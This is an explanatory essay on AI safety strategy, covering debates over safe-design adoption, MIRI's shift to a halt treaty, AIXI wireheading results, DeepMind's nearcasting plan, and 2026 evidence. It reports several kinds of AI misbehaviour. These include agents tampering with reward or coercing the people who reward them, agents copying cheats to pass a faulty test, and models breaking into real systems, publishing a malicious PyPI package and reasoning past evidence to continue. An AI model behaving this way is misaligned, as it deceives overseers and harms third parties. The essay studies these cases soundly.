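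*Unbounded analysis* argues that realistic detail can even hinder understanding, because Deep Blue's code would have taught Poe less than Shannon's outline. But Yudkowsky also warns that mistakes in an unbounded program are easier to miss because nobody can run it. A theorist can also simplify the real difficulty away. Suppose an AI has to decide whether a successor it might build would keep the AI's goals. The problem becomes trivial if the AI can simulate its successor exactly, but then the AI must be larger than the successor. This excludes the case that mattered, where the successor is at least as large as the AI. Yudkowsky regards a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign.

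The chess example doesn't show that practical questions should wait. In the same paper, Shannon went on to describe methods a real computer could use, such as counting the pieces and looking only a few moves ahead. He could also tell something about how much computation his unbounded solution required, since it was obvious that no machine would ever search the whole game.

Companies have since built language models with skills that nobody could have written down as a program. Yudkowsky's reply is that theorists already have a short program that should behave superintelligently if it has enough computing power, an impermeable barrier between it and its surroundings, and a reward to maximise, but they have nothing similar for safety. If he is right, that is a good reason to fund theory, but it doesn't make research on adoption less useful.

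### Does having no design leave the cost unknown?

The simplest reason for leaving the question of difficulty until later is that without a design there is nothing to measure. But Yudkowsky made an estimate without one in 2001, when he expected even a very rushed project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. He concluded that careless rivals would have no huge advantage, since differences in funding and talent would matter more.

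Yudkowsky made an exception for a world with far more computing power than AI required. Developers could then evolve AIs automatically instead of designing them, and safety would take up most of the programmers' time, so any project that skipped it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive this with ten leading projects but not with a hundred. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each project independently has a 95% chance of taking safety seriously, the chance that all of them do is about 60% for ten projects (0.95¹⁰) and about 0.6% for a hundred (0.95¹⁰⁰).

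Today's developers train large neural networks by adjusting them automatically, using enormous amounts of computing power. This is closer to Yudkowsky's exception than to the carefully designed AI he had in mind. He had identified, before a design existed, a condition under which safety would be expensive and adoption would become the step most likely to fail.

Yudkowsky's main estimate, of 10% extra work, did less well, even by his own later judgement. In 2017 he wrote in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* that a careful project would need a lead of more than a year over less cautious ones. He derived neither figure from data, and the first measures labour while the second measures lead time. Still, the two guesses call for very different plans, so it would be worth some effort to find out which is nearer the truth.

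Theorists can sometimes do better than guess. In 2013 Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, criticised the institute for neglecting imperfect safety measures, and a member of the institute replied in the comments with an argument about self-improving AI. If an AI rewrites itself n times, and each rewrite has an independent probability p of corrupting its goals, the chance that its goals survive is

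(1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI rewrites itself a billion times, with a one-in-a-million risk of becoming unsafe each time, the chance that it stays safe throughout is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Even with a one-in-a-billion risk, the chance is only 37%. A safe design for such an AI would therefore need some way to stop the risks from adding up. This argument assumes an AI that rewrites itself a great many times, which today's language models don't ordinarily do. The same commenter compared attaching safety to a finished AI with making Google Maps play chess by means of its route search. That comparison is about how difficult the work would be, and the commenter could make it without having a design.

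In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also estimated that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work. He compared this with a change in neural networks. For decades, many researchers passed signals through a curve called the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), before adopting the simpler max(0, x), which takes one line of code and often works much better.

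The textbook may make implementation look easier than it is, because it would include what engineers had learned from a century of building such systems. A safe design might come with none of that experience. Even six months would be too long if a rival were three months from finishing something dangerous.

*AGI Ruin* gives a reason to think finding the right ideas is harder than using them. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI* goes further, saying that people who have been working on engineering-style specifications for AGI since 2022 are "wasting their time". The criticism comes from a physicist who spent six years at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems, so it does not reflect a general contempt for specifications. But it applies to detailed technical requirements, and someone could accept it and still want to know whether companies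 would pay for a safe design.

### A head start from theory

Sotala and Fox reported in their critique that members of the institute had another reason for not worrying about competition. They expected their own design to have a "decisive implementation advantage". They reasoned that safety could not be added at the end, so safety researchers would have to settle basic questions about how an intelligent system works. The answers would save a great deal of effort for anyone building an AGI, and the institute would have them first. Others would succeed only when hardware was powerful enough for something close to brute force. If they were right, the safe design would be the quickest to build, so it would win without help from regulators.

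That didn't happen, and the leading systems came from companies that trained ever larger neural networks. The institute was therefore closer to the truth about brute force than about who would be first. By the early 2020s it had admitted that the research programme it announced in 2017 had largely failed. Some former members tried to continue the theoretical work elsewhere, but a network set up to do so had received relatively little funding, according to a comment on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Nobody completed the theory, so nobody knows whether it would have given its owners an advantage. Any advantage would have been useful only if the theory had been ready before the brute-force systems were.

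A theory that helps its discoverers build an AGI would also help anyone who stole it. In 2017 Yudkowsky guessed that if the key ideas leaked from a careful project, someone else could build a dangerous AGI in less time and with a tenth of the labour. The discoverers would therefore need secrecy and a trustworthy employer before they made the discovery. The more useful the theory is for building AGI, the less sensible it is to put off deciding who will control it.

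### Who runs the leading projects

Yudkowsky predicted in 2001 that the most advanced projects would be best able to handle safety, but by 2017 he no longer believed any of them was good enough. He wrote *Six Dimensions* in answer to an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would need. In it he complained that someone who wanted to help humanity had no project to join, and listed six requirements. The last column below shows which of the four steps each requirement mainly affects: finding the design (D), building it (B), adoption (A) or control (C).

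| Requirement | What Yudkowsky considered adequate | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the board, understands the danger | C |
| Closed research | Information reaches only the staff who need it | A |
| Security | Major governments can't quietly steal the work without unusual effort | A |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders put avoiding disaster first and want a good future for everyone | C |
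| Alignment mindset | A technical leader who can invent new safety measures has almost unlimited authority | D, B |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of all others | B |

Only one of the six has much to do with finding the design. The others concern the organisation that will use it. Yudkowsky expected the people running the first AGI to have a veto over everything important that anyone later did with such technology, and he thought the result could be worse than extinction if they used it badly.

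His verdict on the companies is weak evidence about them because his standard was personal. He wrote that a project's approach to alignment would essentially have to depend on trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares, with a possible exception for the researcher Paul Christiano.

The events of 2026 give a better test. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that AI agents had begun breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, two months before the hacking of Hugging Face, and complain that OpenAI was slow to disclose what had happened. They are campaigning against the AI companies, but the hacking is not in dispute. It suggests that the developers of the most advanced systems were not handling safety well, though it doesn't show that anyone else would have done better.

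*The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (The Ringer, 2026) recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest on 8 September. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly", in a post reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026). The political analyst Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised anyone could be so certain after six weeks in the job. In explanation, Coxon said he considered Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but thought that competition made real restraint difficult, according to *We May Only Get One Chance To Stop AI*, from the finance newsletter Quoth the Raven (2026). One resignation proves little, but if Coxon is right, the 2001 argument overlooked the possibility that very able researchers may still lack the time or authority to act on what they know.

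### From safe designs to a halt

The Singularity Institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it has largely changed its strategy. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), Yudkowsky said his pessimism was mainly about technical difficulties rather than social ones. He explained that even if a few projects or major governments cooperated, they couldn't stop somebody else from building a deadly AGI three months or two years later. But that explanation is about rivals as much as technology, because a safe design that took five years to find would come too late unless someone could hold the rivals back.

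MIRI's current focus is trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI through discussions with policymakers, according to a March 2026 copy of its research page kept by Longterm Wiki. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes stopping dangerous advances until development can continue without catastrophic risk, while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. MIRI (2026) wrote in May that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". In October it updated a memo collecting evidence that China is willing to take part in global AI governance.

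This is close to the policy that Yudkowsky called impossible in 2001. MIRI wants governments to provide the time needed to find a safe design, so it now studies what governments want and how they could check on one another. It has not decided that finding a safe design is easy or no longer matters.

The treaty avoids one of his old objections. He had argued that no court could verify that an AI was friendly, but a halt doesn't require that. Scher and colleagues propose to limit the computing power used for training and to track the chips, which inspectors can count. His other objection, that some country or group would refuse to comply, still applies. The parties would also have to agree on when development was safe enough to resume and who would decide.

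## The case for studying adoption before the design exists

MIRI's search for a safe design had stalled before it turned to the question of what governments and rival developers would do. A few critics had urged it to take that question seriously much earlier, when it was still called the Singularity Institute. They argued that a safe design changes nothing if developers build something else.

Seat belts are a small-scale example of a safe design that people were slow to adopt. Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point belt for Volvo in 1959, and Volvo let other carmakers use the patent for free. Yet in the early 1980s only about one in seven Americans wore a belt. Use rose quickly after states began to require it, starting with New York in 1984. An unbelted driver mostly endangers himself, but a single developer who rejects a safe AGI design might endanger everyone.

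Analysts can learn a good deal about adoption without a design. They can ask which organisations could afford to build an AGI, what powers governments have over them, and how long a new law takes to pass. They can also reason conditionally about the design. Whatever it turns out to be, a developer with a six-month lead could still finish first if the safe design took five extra months to build, but not if it took eight.

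*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes one of the pressures that any design will face. Employers automate work to save money, and the US Air Force's chief scientist expected the greatest savings to come from needing fewer people. A safe design that needs constant human supervision loses some of those savings. If a system takes 10,000 actions a day and a person must spend 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take about 83 hours a day, which requires more than ten people on eight-hour shifts. Nobody knows yet whether a safe AGI would need such approval, but designers already have a good reason to avoid it.

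### Hibbard's forecast of 2003

Bill Hibbard made an early case for this kind of analysis in his May 2003 critique of the institute. He expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas, and he thought many of them would want AI to serve everyone. But he expected wealthy organisations to get the ideas, because researchers would publish them, sell them or work for those organisations, or because a government would seize them. Corporations would then build AIs that valued profit, and governments would build AIs that valued political and military power.

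In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) added that the institute was unlikely to reach AGI before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense or the Japanese government. Even if it did, he expected the US government to take over the project. He cited the case of George Davida, a computer scientist whom the government ordered to keep quiet after he applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. But Hibbard also wrote that the government later more or less gave up trying to suppress such research.

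Yudkowsky had answered the first critique by saying that Hibbard's political advice assumed a very different kind of AI. He listed six assumptions and rejected them all, including that an AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, that AIs will enter society gradually with no sudden takeoff, and that government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. He worried about people who got the definitions wrong, but not about conflicts of interest, because he thought anyone able to build a friendly AI would understand cooperation too well to fight over its values. Hibbard replied that he had never called safe AI easy or its regulation simple, and that algorithms essential to intelligence would not stay secret from powerful organisations.

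Later that month Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the odds. Hibbard proposed requiring any machine that learns and can perform at least 10¹⁵ operations per second to start with human happiness as its only goal. Software trained by experts would recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. To enforce the rule, he suggested chips that stop working in large clusters unless they have an inspection certificate, inspectors inside design teams, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He reasoned that there are few chip factories, and that a large project employs so many people that some will talk.

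### Hibbard's forecast in 2026

Hibbard was largely right about the organisations. Companies including Google and Microsoft are paying tens of billions of dollars each for the largest AI data centres, well above the $5 billion he had predicted for the most powerful computers. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google's rivals soon used it. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and created a profit-making arm four years later, largely to pay for computing power. These predictions could have turned out wrong. Yudkowsky, for example, had warned in 2001 that a lone hacker would eventually be able to build an AI.

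Hibbard's ideas about enforcement have also lasted. MIRI's draft treaty of 2025 relies on tracking chips, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. But his own threshold is out of date, because the rule he meant for giant machines would now apply to single chips. He expected the technology of the time to reach its limit at chips of about 10¹² operations per second, whereas a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ at the precision AI developers use.

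Hibbard's predictions about politics and values were less accurate. He thought the public would reject unregulated AI just as it would reject unregulated nuclear power, but companies built today's leading systems without government inspectors in their design teams. Those companies also haven't simply told their AIs to maximise profit. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models to follow a written constitution that includes ethical principles. Hibbard expected the dangerous AIs to be those that form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots, but the most alarming incidents of 2026 involved agents breaking into computers.

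Hibbard's worst mistake was about the design itself. Yudkowsky objected that an AI that valued signs of happiness could satisfy itself with quintillions of tiny mannequins, and would appear to work until it could replace people with them. In his 2005 critique, Hibbard complained that this assumes a superintelligent mind that can't tell people from mannequins. But an AI could know the difference and still prefer the mannequins if its reward depended on smiles.

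Yudkowsky was also right that officials would not be able to judge a design by looking at it, since even developers cannot do that reliably with a large neural network. So Hibbard was right about money and ownership but wrong about much of the technical problem, as one would expect if people can study adoption before they understand the design. He is only one forecaster, though, and hindsight makes his successes easy to pick out.

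### Fox and Sotala on the race to build

Fox and Sotala's January 2013 critique was more sympathetic to the institute. They described its plan as developing the perfect theory and then using it to build a safe AGI before anyone else built an AGI. The institute led on theory because almost nobody else was working on it, but Fox and Sotala saw no reason to expect it to lead on building, since a team that will use any method that works is likely to finish before one that also needs a proof.

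Some of the institute's own people agreed. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a member said the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", a clumsy assembly quite unlike a system built for safety from the start. A member who replied to Fox and Sotala said the institute's design probably wouldn't have a lead, but also doubted that the institute should spend much effort on persuading AGI developers yet. Without clearer arguments and more technical progress, this member thought, outreach might not work on even 10% of the most intelligent AI researchers. That is a good reason to delay a campaign, but research into what would persuade developers could still start at once.

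Fox and Sotala's other main objection was that even a proven design would change when engineers built it. Their example was AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect agent that would need unlimited computing power. Researchers had built toy versions of it, but a practical one would have to differ greatly from the mathematics. The proof might also be wrong. A cryptography research assistant who sided with Yudkowsky in the comments remembered a theorem from a major journal that turned out to be false after a student tried to implement it.

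For both reasons, Fox and Sotala wanted safeguards for imperfect systems, including toolkits for confining an AGI while it was still weak. They illustrated the choice with invented numbers. A theoretical approach might have a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. A cruder approach might have a 40% chance of success, but would then offer only a 40% promise of safety. The chances of a safe outcome are

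0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10 for the theory

0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 for the cruder approach

The cruder approach is better if it offers more than a 25% chance of safety, since 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. Fox and Sotala preferred to pursue both. If the cruder safeguards are a fallback for the 90% of cases in which the theory isn't ready, the total chance of safety is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16, or 0.244. This assumes that work on the fallback takes nothing away from work on the theory.

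### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that the 40% promise of safety was an illusion. He had seen many ideas that their inventors gave a 40% chance of working and that he knew had no chance. He was the member of the institute whose argument about self-improving AI appears in the previous section, and that argument is most damaging here. Over a billion independent self-modifications, even a one-in-a-billion risk at each gives a 63% chance of corrupting the AI's goals at least once. A risk of one in a hundred million, which most engineers would be delighted to achieve in a part, gives a chance above 99.99%. At that higher risk, the cruder approach would be worth almost nothing instead of 0.16. To match the theory's 0.10, it would need a risk of no more than about 1.4 in a billion per modification.

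He also thought that people who accept a 40% chance of success will never discover their mistake, because only someone trying to eliminate the risk would examine a design closely enough to see that its real chance was near zero. So he advised researchers to choose a small part of the problem and find a solution they could know was correct, because this builds skill in a way that guessing at the whole problem doesn't.

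Testing would not help much either. Keeping the total risk over a billion modifications to 1% requires a risk of about one in a hundred billion for each. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, testers would need about 300 billion independent trials without a failure. Later in 2013, Yudkowsky explained in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that this was why he was interested in proofs. If a proof's axioms are true, a billion proved steps add no significant risk of their own.

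He and his colleagues had only a partial solution. An AI that tries to prove its successor safe runs into Löb's theorem, which prevents a consistent formal system of the relevant kind from proving that everything it proves is true. The AI therefore can't simply trust a successor that uses the same system. They found ways round this for some idealised agents but not for agents that reason with probabilities. Twelve years later, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. This slow progress supports Fox and Sotala's fear that the theory would not be ready first.

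### Where the reply depends on its assumptions

Several commenters disputed that the failures are independent. If an AI checks every modification by the same method, the risks are linked. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the method is sound and a 60% chance that it has a fatal flaw. The AI then has a 40% chance of staying safe over a billion modifications, and each early success is some evidence that the method works. Someone could therefore honestly estimate a 40% chance of safety. But a sound method is one that adds no new risk at each step, which is what Yudkowsky wanted designers to demonstrate.

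The risk from each modification might also shrink as the AI becomes more capable. If the first modification has a 1% chance of going wrong and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2% no matter how many modifications the AI makes. The AI could also find and repair its earlier mistakes, though not reliably if those mistakes affect how it recognises errors.

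A more general answer comes from statistics. Suppose the AI's condition has a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means permanent failure, and no modification lowers the score on average. An AI that starts at 0.9 then has at least a 90% chance of never reaching 0, even though the effect of each modification is partly random. The mathematics is sound, but nobody knows how to measure such a score for an AGI or keep it from falling on average.

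The reply also depends on there being a billion rewrites. Today's companies train a new model every few months and test it before release. With an independent 1% risk at each of twenty generations, the chance of at least one failure is 18%, which is serious but far from certain. Much therefore depends on whether AIs will rewrite themselves. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is substantially less likely than people assume. But *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), a blog post, cites Anthropic's argument that AI is already accelerating AI development, and warns that errors in this process compound in structured ways. Such errors would not be independent, though they could still be dangerous.

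Fox and Sotala accepted that theory might be the only option if a hard takeoff was certain to follow soon after the first AGI, but they thought nobody knew that it would. In a slower takeoff, imperfect safeguards might keep early AGIs under control while researchers finished the theory, perhaps with those AGIs' help.

Even if Yudkowsky was right about imperfect safeguards, he had not shown that a safe design would be built before an unsafe one. If crude designs almost never turn out safe and the teams building them are likely to finish first, slowing those teams becomes more urgent. One commenter made this argument in 2013 and suggested spending a sizeable share of the institute's budget on slowing them, for example by hiring away rivals' most promising researchers. MIRI's present campaign for a halt follows the same logic.

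### Would universal adoption be enough?

Hibbard, Fox and Sotala all feared that developers would build something other than a safe design. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that society could suffer serious harm even if every system were aligned, meaning it did what its specification required. The paper is about the effects of using such systems, not whether developers would choose them.

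Großmann's main claim on this point is that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned as a group. In one experiment that Großmann cites, researchers built teams of agents from models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The teams achieved business goals more effectively than single agents, but their solutions followed ethical principles less well. Hibbard had predicted that companies would give their AIs the value of profit. This result suggests that the way a company organises its AIs can also favour commercial aims, whatever values it trains into them. Großmann concedes that none of the studies of groups showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

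Other harms don't require a group of agents. Many institutions depend on complaints and applications taking effort to write, and AI can make them so easy to write that offices set up for the number people write unaided can't keep up. An aligned system might also help a small group of hackers by explaining unfamiliar software and interpreting its logs. Each answer could be acceptable on its own, but together they might enable an attack that the group would otherwise have abandoned.

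Großmann also argues that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. Yudkowsky uses the same arithmetic, but the failure he considers, a corrupted goal, may persist in every later version of an AI. A bad answer to one user usually does limited damage, so Großmann's point is strongest for failures that spread, such as those of an AI that can copy itself.

If the argument is right, it affects the search for a design as well as its adoption. A design that was harmless in one laboratory but disastrous in a million copies would not be safe. So researchers would need some idea of how many systems people will run, for what purposes and in what combinations, before they could say they had found a safe design.

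Großmann disagrees with MIRI's call to stop AI development until somebody solves alignment, because a solution may never come and waiting for one could delay measures that people already need. Großmann recommends investing now in stronger institutions, watching how AI affects society and responding quickly to harm, but also says that small changes in a complex society can have large, unforeseen effects, which makes adoption hard to predict in detail. Großmann's case for acting early therefore relies less on forecasts than Hibbard's did. For example, an office can prepare for a surge in machine-written applications without knowing which company's AI will write them.

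## Do findings made without the real system carry over to it?

Keeping an AGI from deceiving its operators requires knowing far more about it than preparing for its effects does. Until the AGI exists, researchers can only study something else. Some study an idealised mathematical model of an agent, and others study a stand-in design, usually the most capable AI of the day.

A theorem about an idealised model typically states that any agent with a certain property will behave in a certain way. It applies to an AGI that has the property, or comes close enough, and has the opportunity to behave that way. A test on a stand-in system shows how that system behaved under particular conditions. It is informative about an AGI only if whatever caused the behaviour is also present in the AGI. Disputes about whether either kind of finding carries over are about assumptions, and people can check many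 of these before an AGI exists.

### AIXI and exploratory engineering

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the laws of physics allow someone to write the Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin, though nobody then had the tools. The engineer Eric Drexler later named this kind of work "exploratory engineering". *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) proposed doing the same for AI safety. Muehlhauser and Hibbard admitted that they were stretching Drexler's term. Feynman's conclusion applies to every device, because every device obeys physics, while their conclusions apply only to AIs with a particular mathematical form.

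That form comes from AIXI, the perfect but unbuildable agent that Fox and Sotala used as an example. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed it to earn as much reward as possible in any environment. AIXI treats the world as a computer program whose code it can't see, and considers every program that might be producing its observations. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so AIXI favours simple explanations. A 10-bit program, for example, starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI drops the programs that its observations contradict. For each course of action, it then calculates the reward each remaining program would produce, averages these rewards by weight, and picks the action with the highest average.

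No computer can run this calculation in full. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore relied on versions of AIXI that assume a finite world, and they maintained that the results they collected don't depend on infinite computation. Other researchers had built an approximation of AIXI that plays Pac-Man, though some experts doubted that such approximations would ever lead to human-level AI. But because AIXI is exactly defined, theorists can use it to reason rigorously about reward-seeking agents that nobody has built.

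### Delusion boxes and stolen rewards

In the 1950s, experimenters let rats press a lever that sent current into the reward centre of their brains, and the rats kept pressing it instead of eating. AI researchers call the equivalent behaviour in a machine "wireheading". Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which AIXI-like agents would do it. They gave each agent a "delusion box", which lets the agent replace its observations with any others it chooses, including a perfect score.

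Their argument for a reward-maximising agent is short. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box works, and r the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it can earn honestly. Using the box is worth at least P, because a working box delivers the maximum of 1 every time. Refusing it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The agent is therefore sure to prefer the box when

P > 1 / (2 − r)

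An agent that can earn an average of 0.5 honestly will use the box once it is more than 67% confident that the box works. For an agent that can earn 0.8, the threshold is 83%. Exploring can bring that confidence as close to 100% as the agent likes, so an agent whose honest average is below 1 ends up using the box.

Ring and Orseau concluded that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their observations would use the box too. An agent built to gain knowledge would not use it consistently, because it learns little from inputs it has faked. They also found that if the world can rewrite the agent's code, the reward-maximiser behaves, under reasonable conditions, as if its only task were to survive. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, noted that the arguments about the box, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

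Daniel Dewey reached a related result in 2011 without a delusion box. He argued that an AIXI-like agent will find whatever part of its surroundings produces its reward and change it, if that part is within its reach. An agent that depends on people for approval, for example, will try to replace them with a mechanism that approves more reliably. Dewey proposed instead building "value learners", agents that try to satisfy preferences they don't yet know. Their designers must first define what counts as evidence about those preferences.

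Hibbard thought an agent could avoid wireheading only if it started with some knowledge of its environment, had a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) instead of a reward signal, and applied that function to its internal model of the world instead of its raw observations. He got the idea from thinking about his dogs while they were out of sight. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about how they were, not about what he could see.

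A cleaning robot shows the difference. If it earns reward when its camera sees no dirt, it can cover the camera. Under Hibbard's scheme its utility would be

u = P(clean) × 1 + P(dirty) × 0

where both probabilities come from its model of the room. Covering the camera might leave P(clean) at 0.1, while mopping would raise it to 0.95, so the robot mops. For this to work, the designers have to describe a clean floor before the robot has learned its model, and the description has to match something in the model once it has. Hibbard supported the scheme with two worked examples and acknowledged that he had no general proof.

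Later researchers restated the problem for more ordinary systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave the example of a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor counting its score, and warned that an agent rewarded by a person would have a reason to coerce that person. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used causal diagrams to work out when an agent has a motive to tamper, but left open what kind of agent would be able to.

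### Analysing AGI as if it will resemble today's AI

In August 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, named the stand-in method "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI as if it will arrive in a world much like today's. He imagined a company that expects to build such an AI within a year, by training a model with human feedback on many different tasks. The company has between six months and two years before a rival could deploy one, and he asked what it should do with that time. A scenario this specific is easier to criticise, but it goes out of date. Companies still train models by reinforcement learning on many tasks, as he assumed, but automatic tests now do much of the grading instead of people.

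The most thorough plan of this kind is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It considers an AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that such a system will exist by 2030, so they want safety measures that developers can quickly add to current AI development methods. Their plan rests on five assumptions. They explain the consequences of being wrong most fully for the first, and most of the other entries in the last column follow from the reasons they give.

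| Assumption | What the plan gains from it | What the plan loses if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep relying on learning and search, with more computing power and data | Measures for today's models will also suit AGI | If progress stalls, much of the research is wasted, but the danger shrinks too. If a new method takes over, many of the plans no longer apply |
| AI ability will not stop at the human level | A reason to use AIs to help supervise other AIs | Very little, since human supervisors could keep up |
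| AGI could come soon or late | A reason to prefer measures that are ready at any time | If AGI is decades away, the slower theoretical work that might have made it safer |
| AI may speed up AI research | A reason to hand more of the safety research to AIs | Little if research doesn't speed up. If only the work on capabilities does, safety measures may come too late |
| Ability will not jump suddenly for a given increase in computing power and research effort | Time to test each measure and postpone more distant dangers | The postponed dangers could arrive without warning |

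The plan is most vulnerable to a new method of building AI and to a sudden jump in ability. On gradual progress, Shah and colleagues cite a study that predicted scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points when computing power rose tenfold. That margin is wide enough that a predicted score of 60% could turn out to be 80%. Another study predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point from models that had used a twentieth of the computing power. Scores on single tasks are harder to predict, and Shah and colleagues concede that a few have jumped suddenly.

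They also postponed the problem of goals that change as a system reasons, along with most of the dangers of superintelligence. The plan excluded harms that arise from many people, organisations or AIs acting together. They wrote that addressing these harms often requires new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't supply.

### Cheating among AI agents

Experiments and accidents in 2026 allow a partial check on both methods. The largest experiment concerns reward hacking, passing an automatic test by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly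 by submitting correct code or reporting the fault, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, about 80% of them from a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled as accepted or rejected. The main results for that model, taken from several of the experiments, were:

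| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, then a new problem with an empty record | 70% |

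The last figure compares with 32% for agents that had also seen an empty record on the earlier problem. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in every network and labelled nothing as accepted. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the same networks.

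Vaid offers two explanations for the copying, and both may be right. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why they copied the same code more often when the record marked it as accepted. They may also learn from a cheat how to pass a test that no honest program can pass, which would explain why many of them copied rejected cheats.

The study has limits, which Vaid acknowledges. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, the planned analysis and a predicted range for each result, which guards against choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data. But Vaid based the ranges on rates from earlier experiments, so they don't test whether anyone can predict how a different kind of system will behave.

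Language models differ enough that a finding about one may not hold for another. Showing the model one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna and from 17% to 58% in its sibling gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Which company's models cheat more may also vary, since another group found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. If a finding fails to carry over between two language models of the same year, a researcher needs a good reason to expect it to carry over to AGI.

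Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. Bad behaviour seems to have spread this way, but the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Agents that attacked real systems

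In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computers. Each happened during a security exercise in which the model had to retrieve hidden text from a target machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the library most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to reach a security company's database.

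In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was a simulation. It withdrew that judgement after further experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its own record and made the signs of a real network clearer, but it carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the history, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic now blames the incidents on recklessness in pursuing the task and on "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

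The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was targeting a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model first persuaded itself that it was inside a copy of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. When researchers reran that episode, the model usually continued the attack.

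Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both faults. For example, one of its models had reasoned its way to price-fixing in a simulated business. Anthropic's tests before release had therefore shown what kind of misbehaviour to expect, but not how severe it would be. None of those tests had included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

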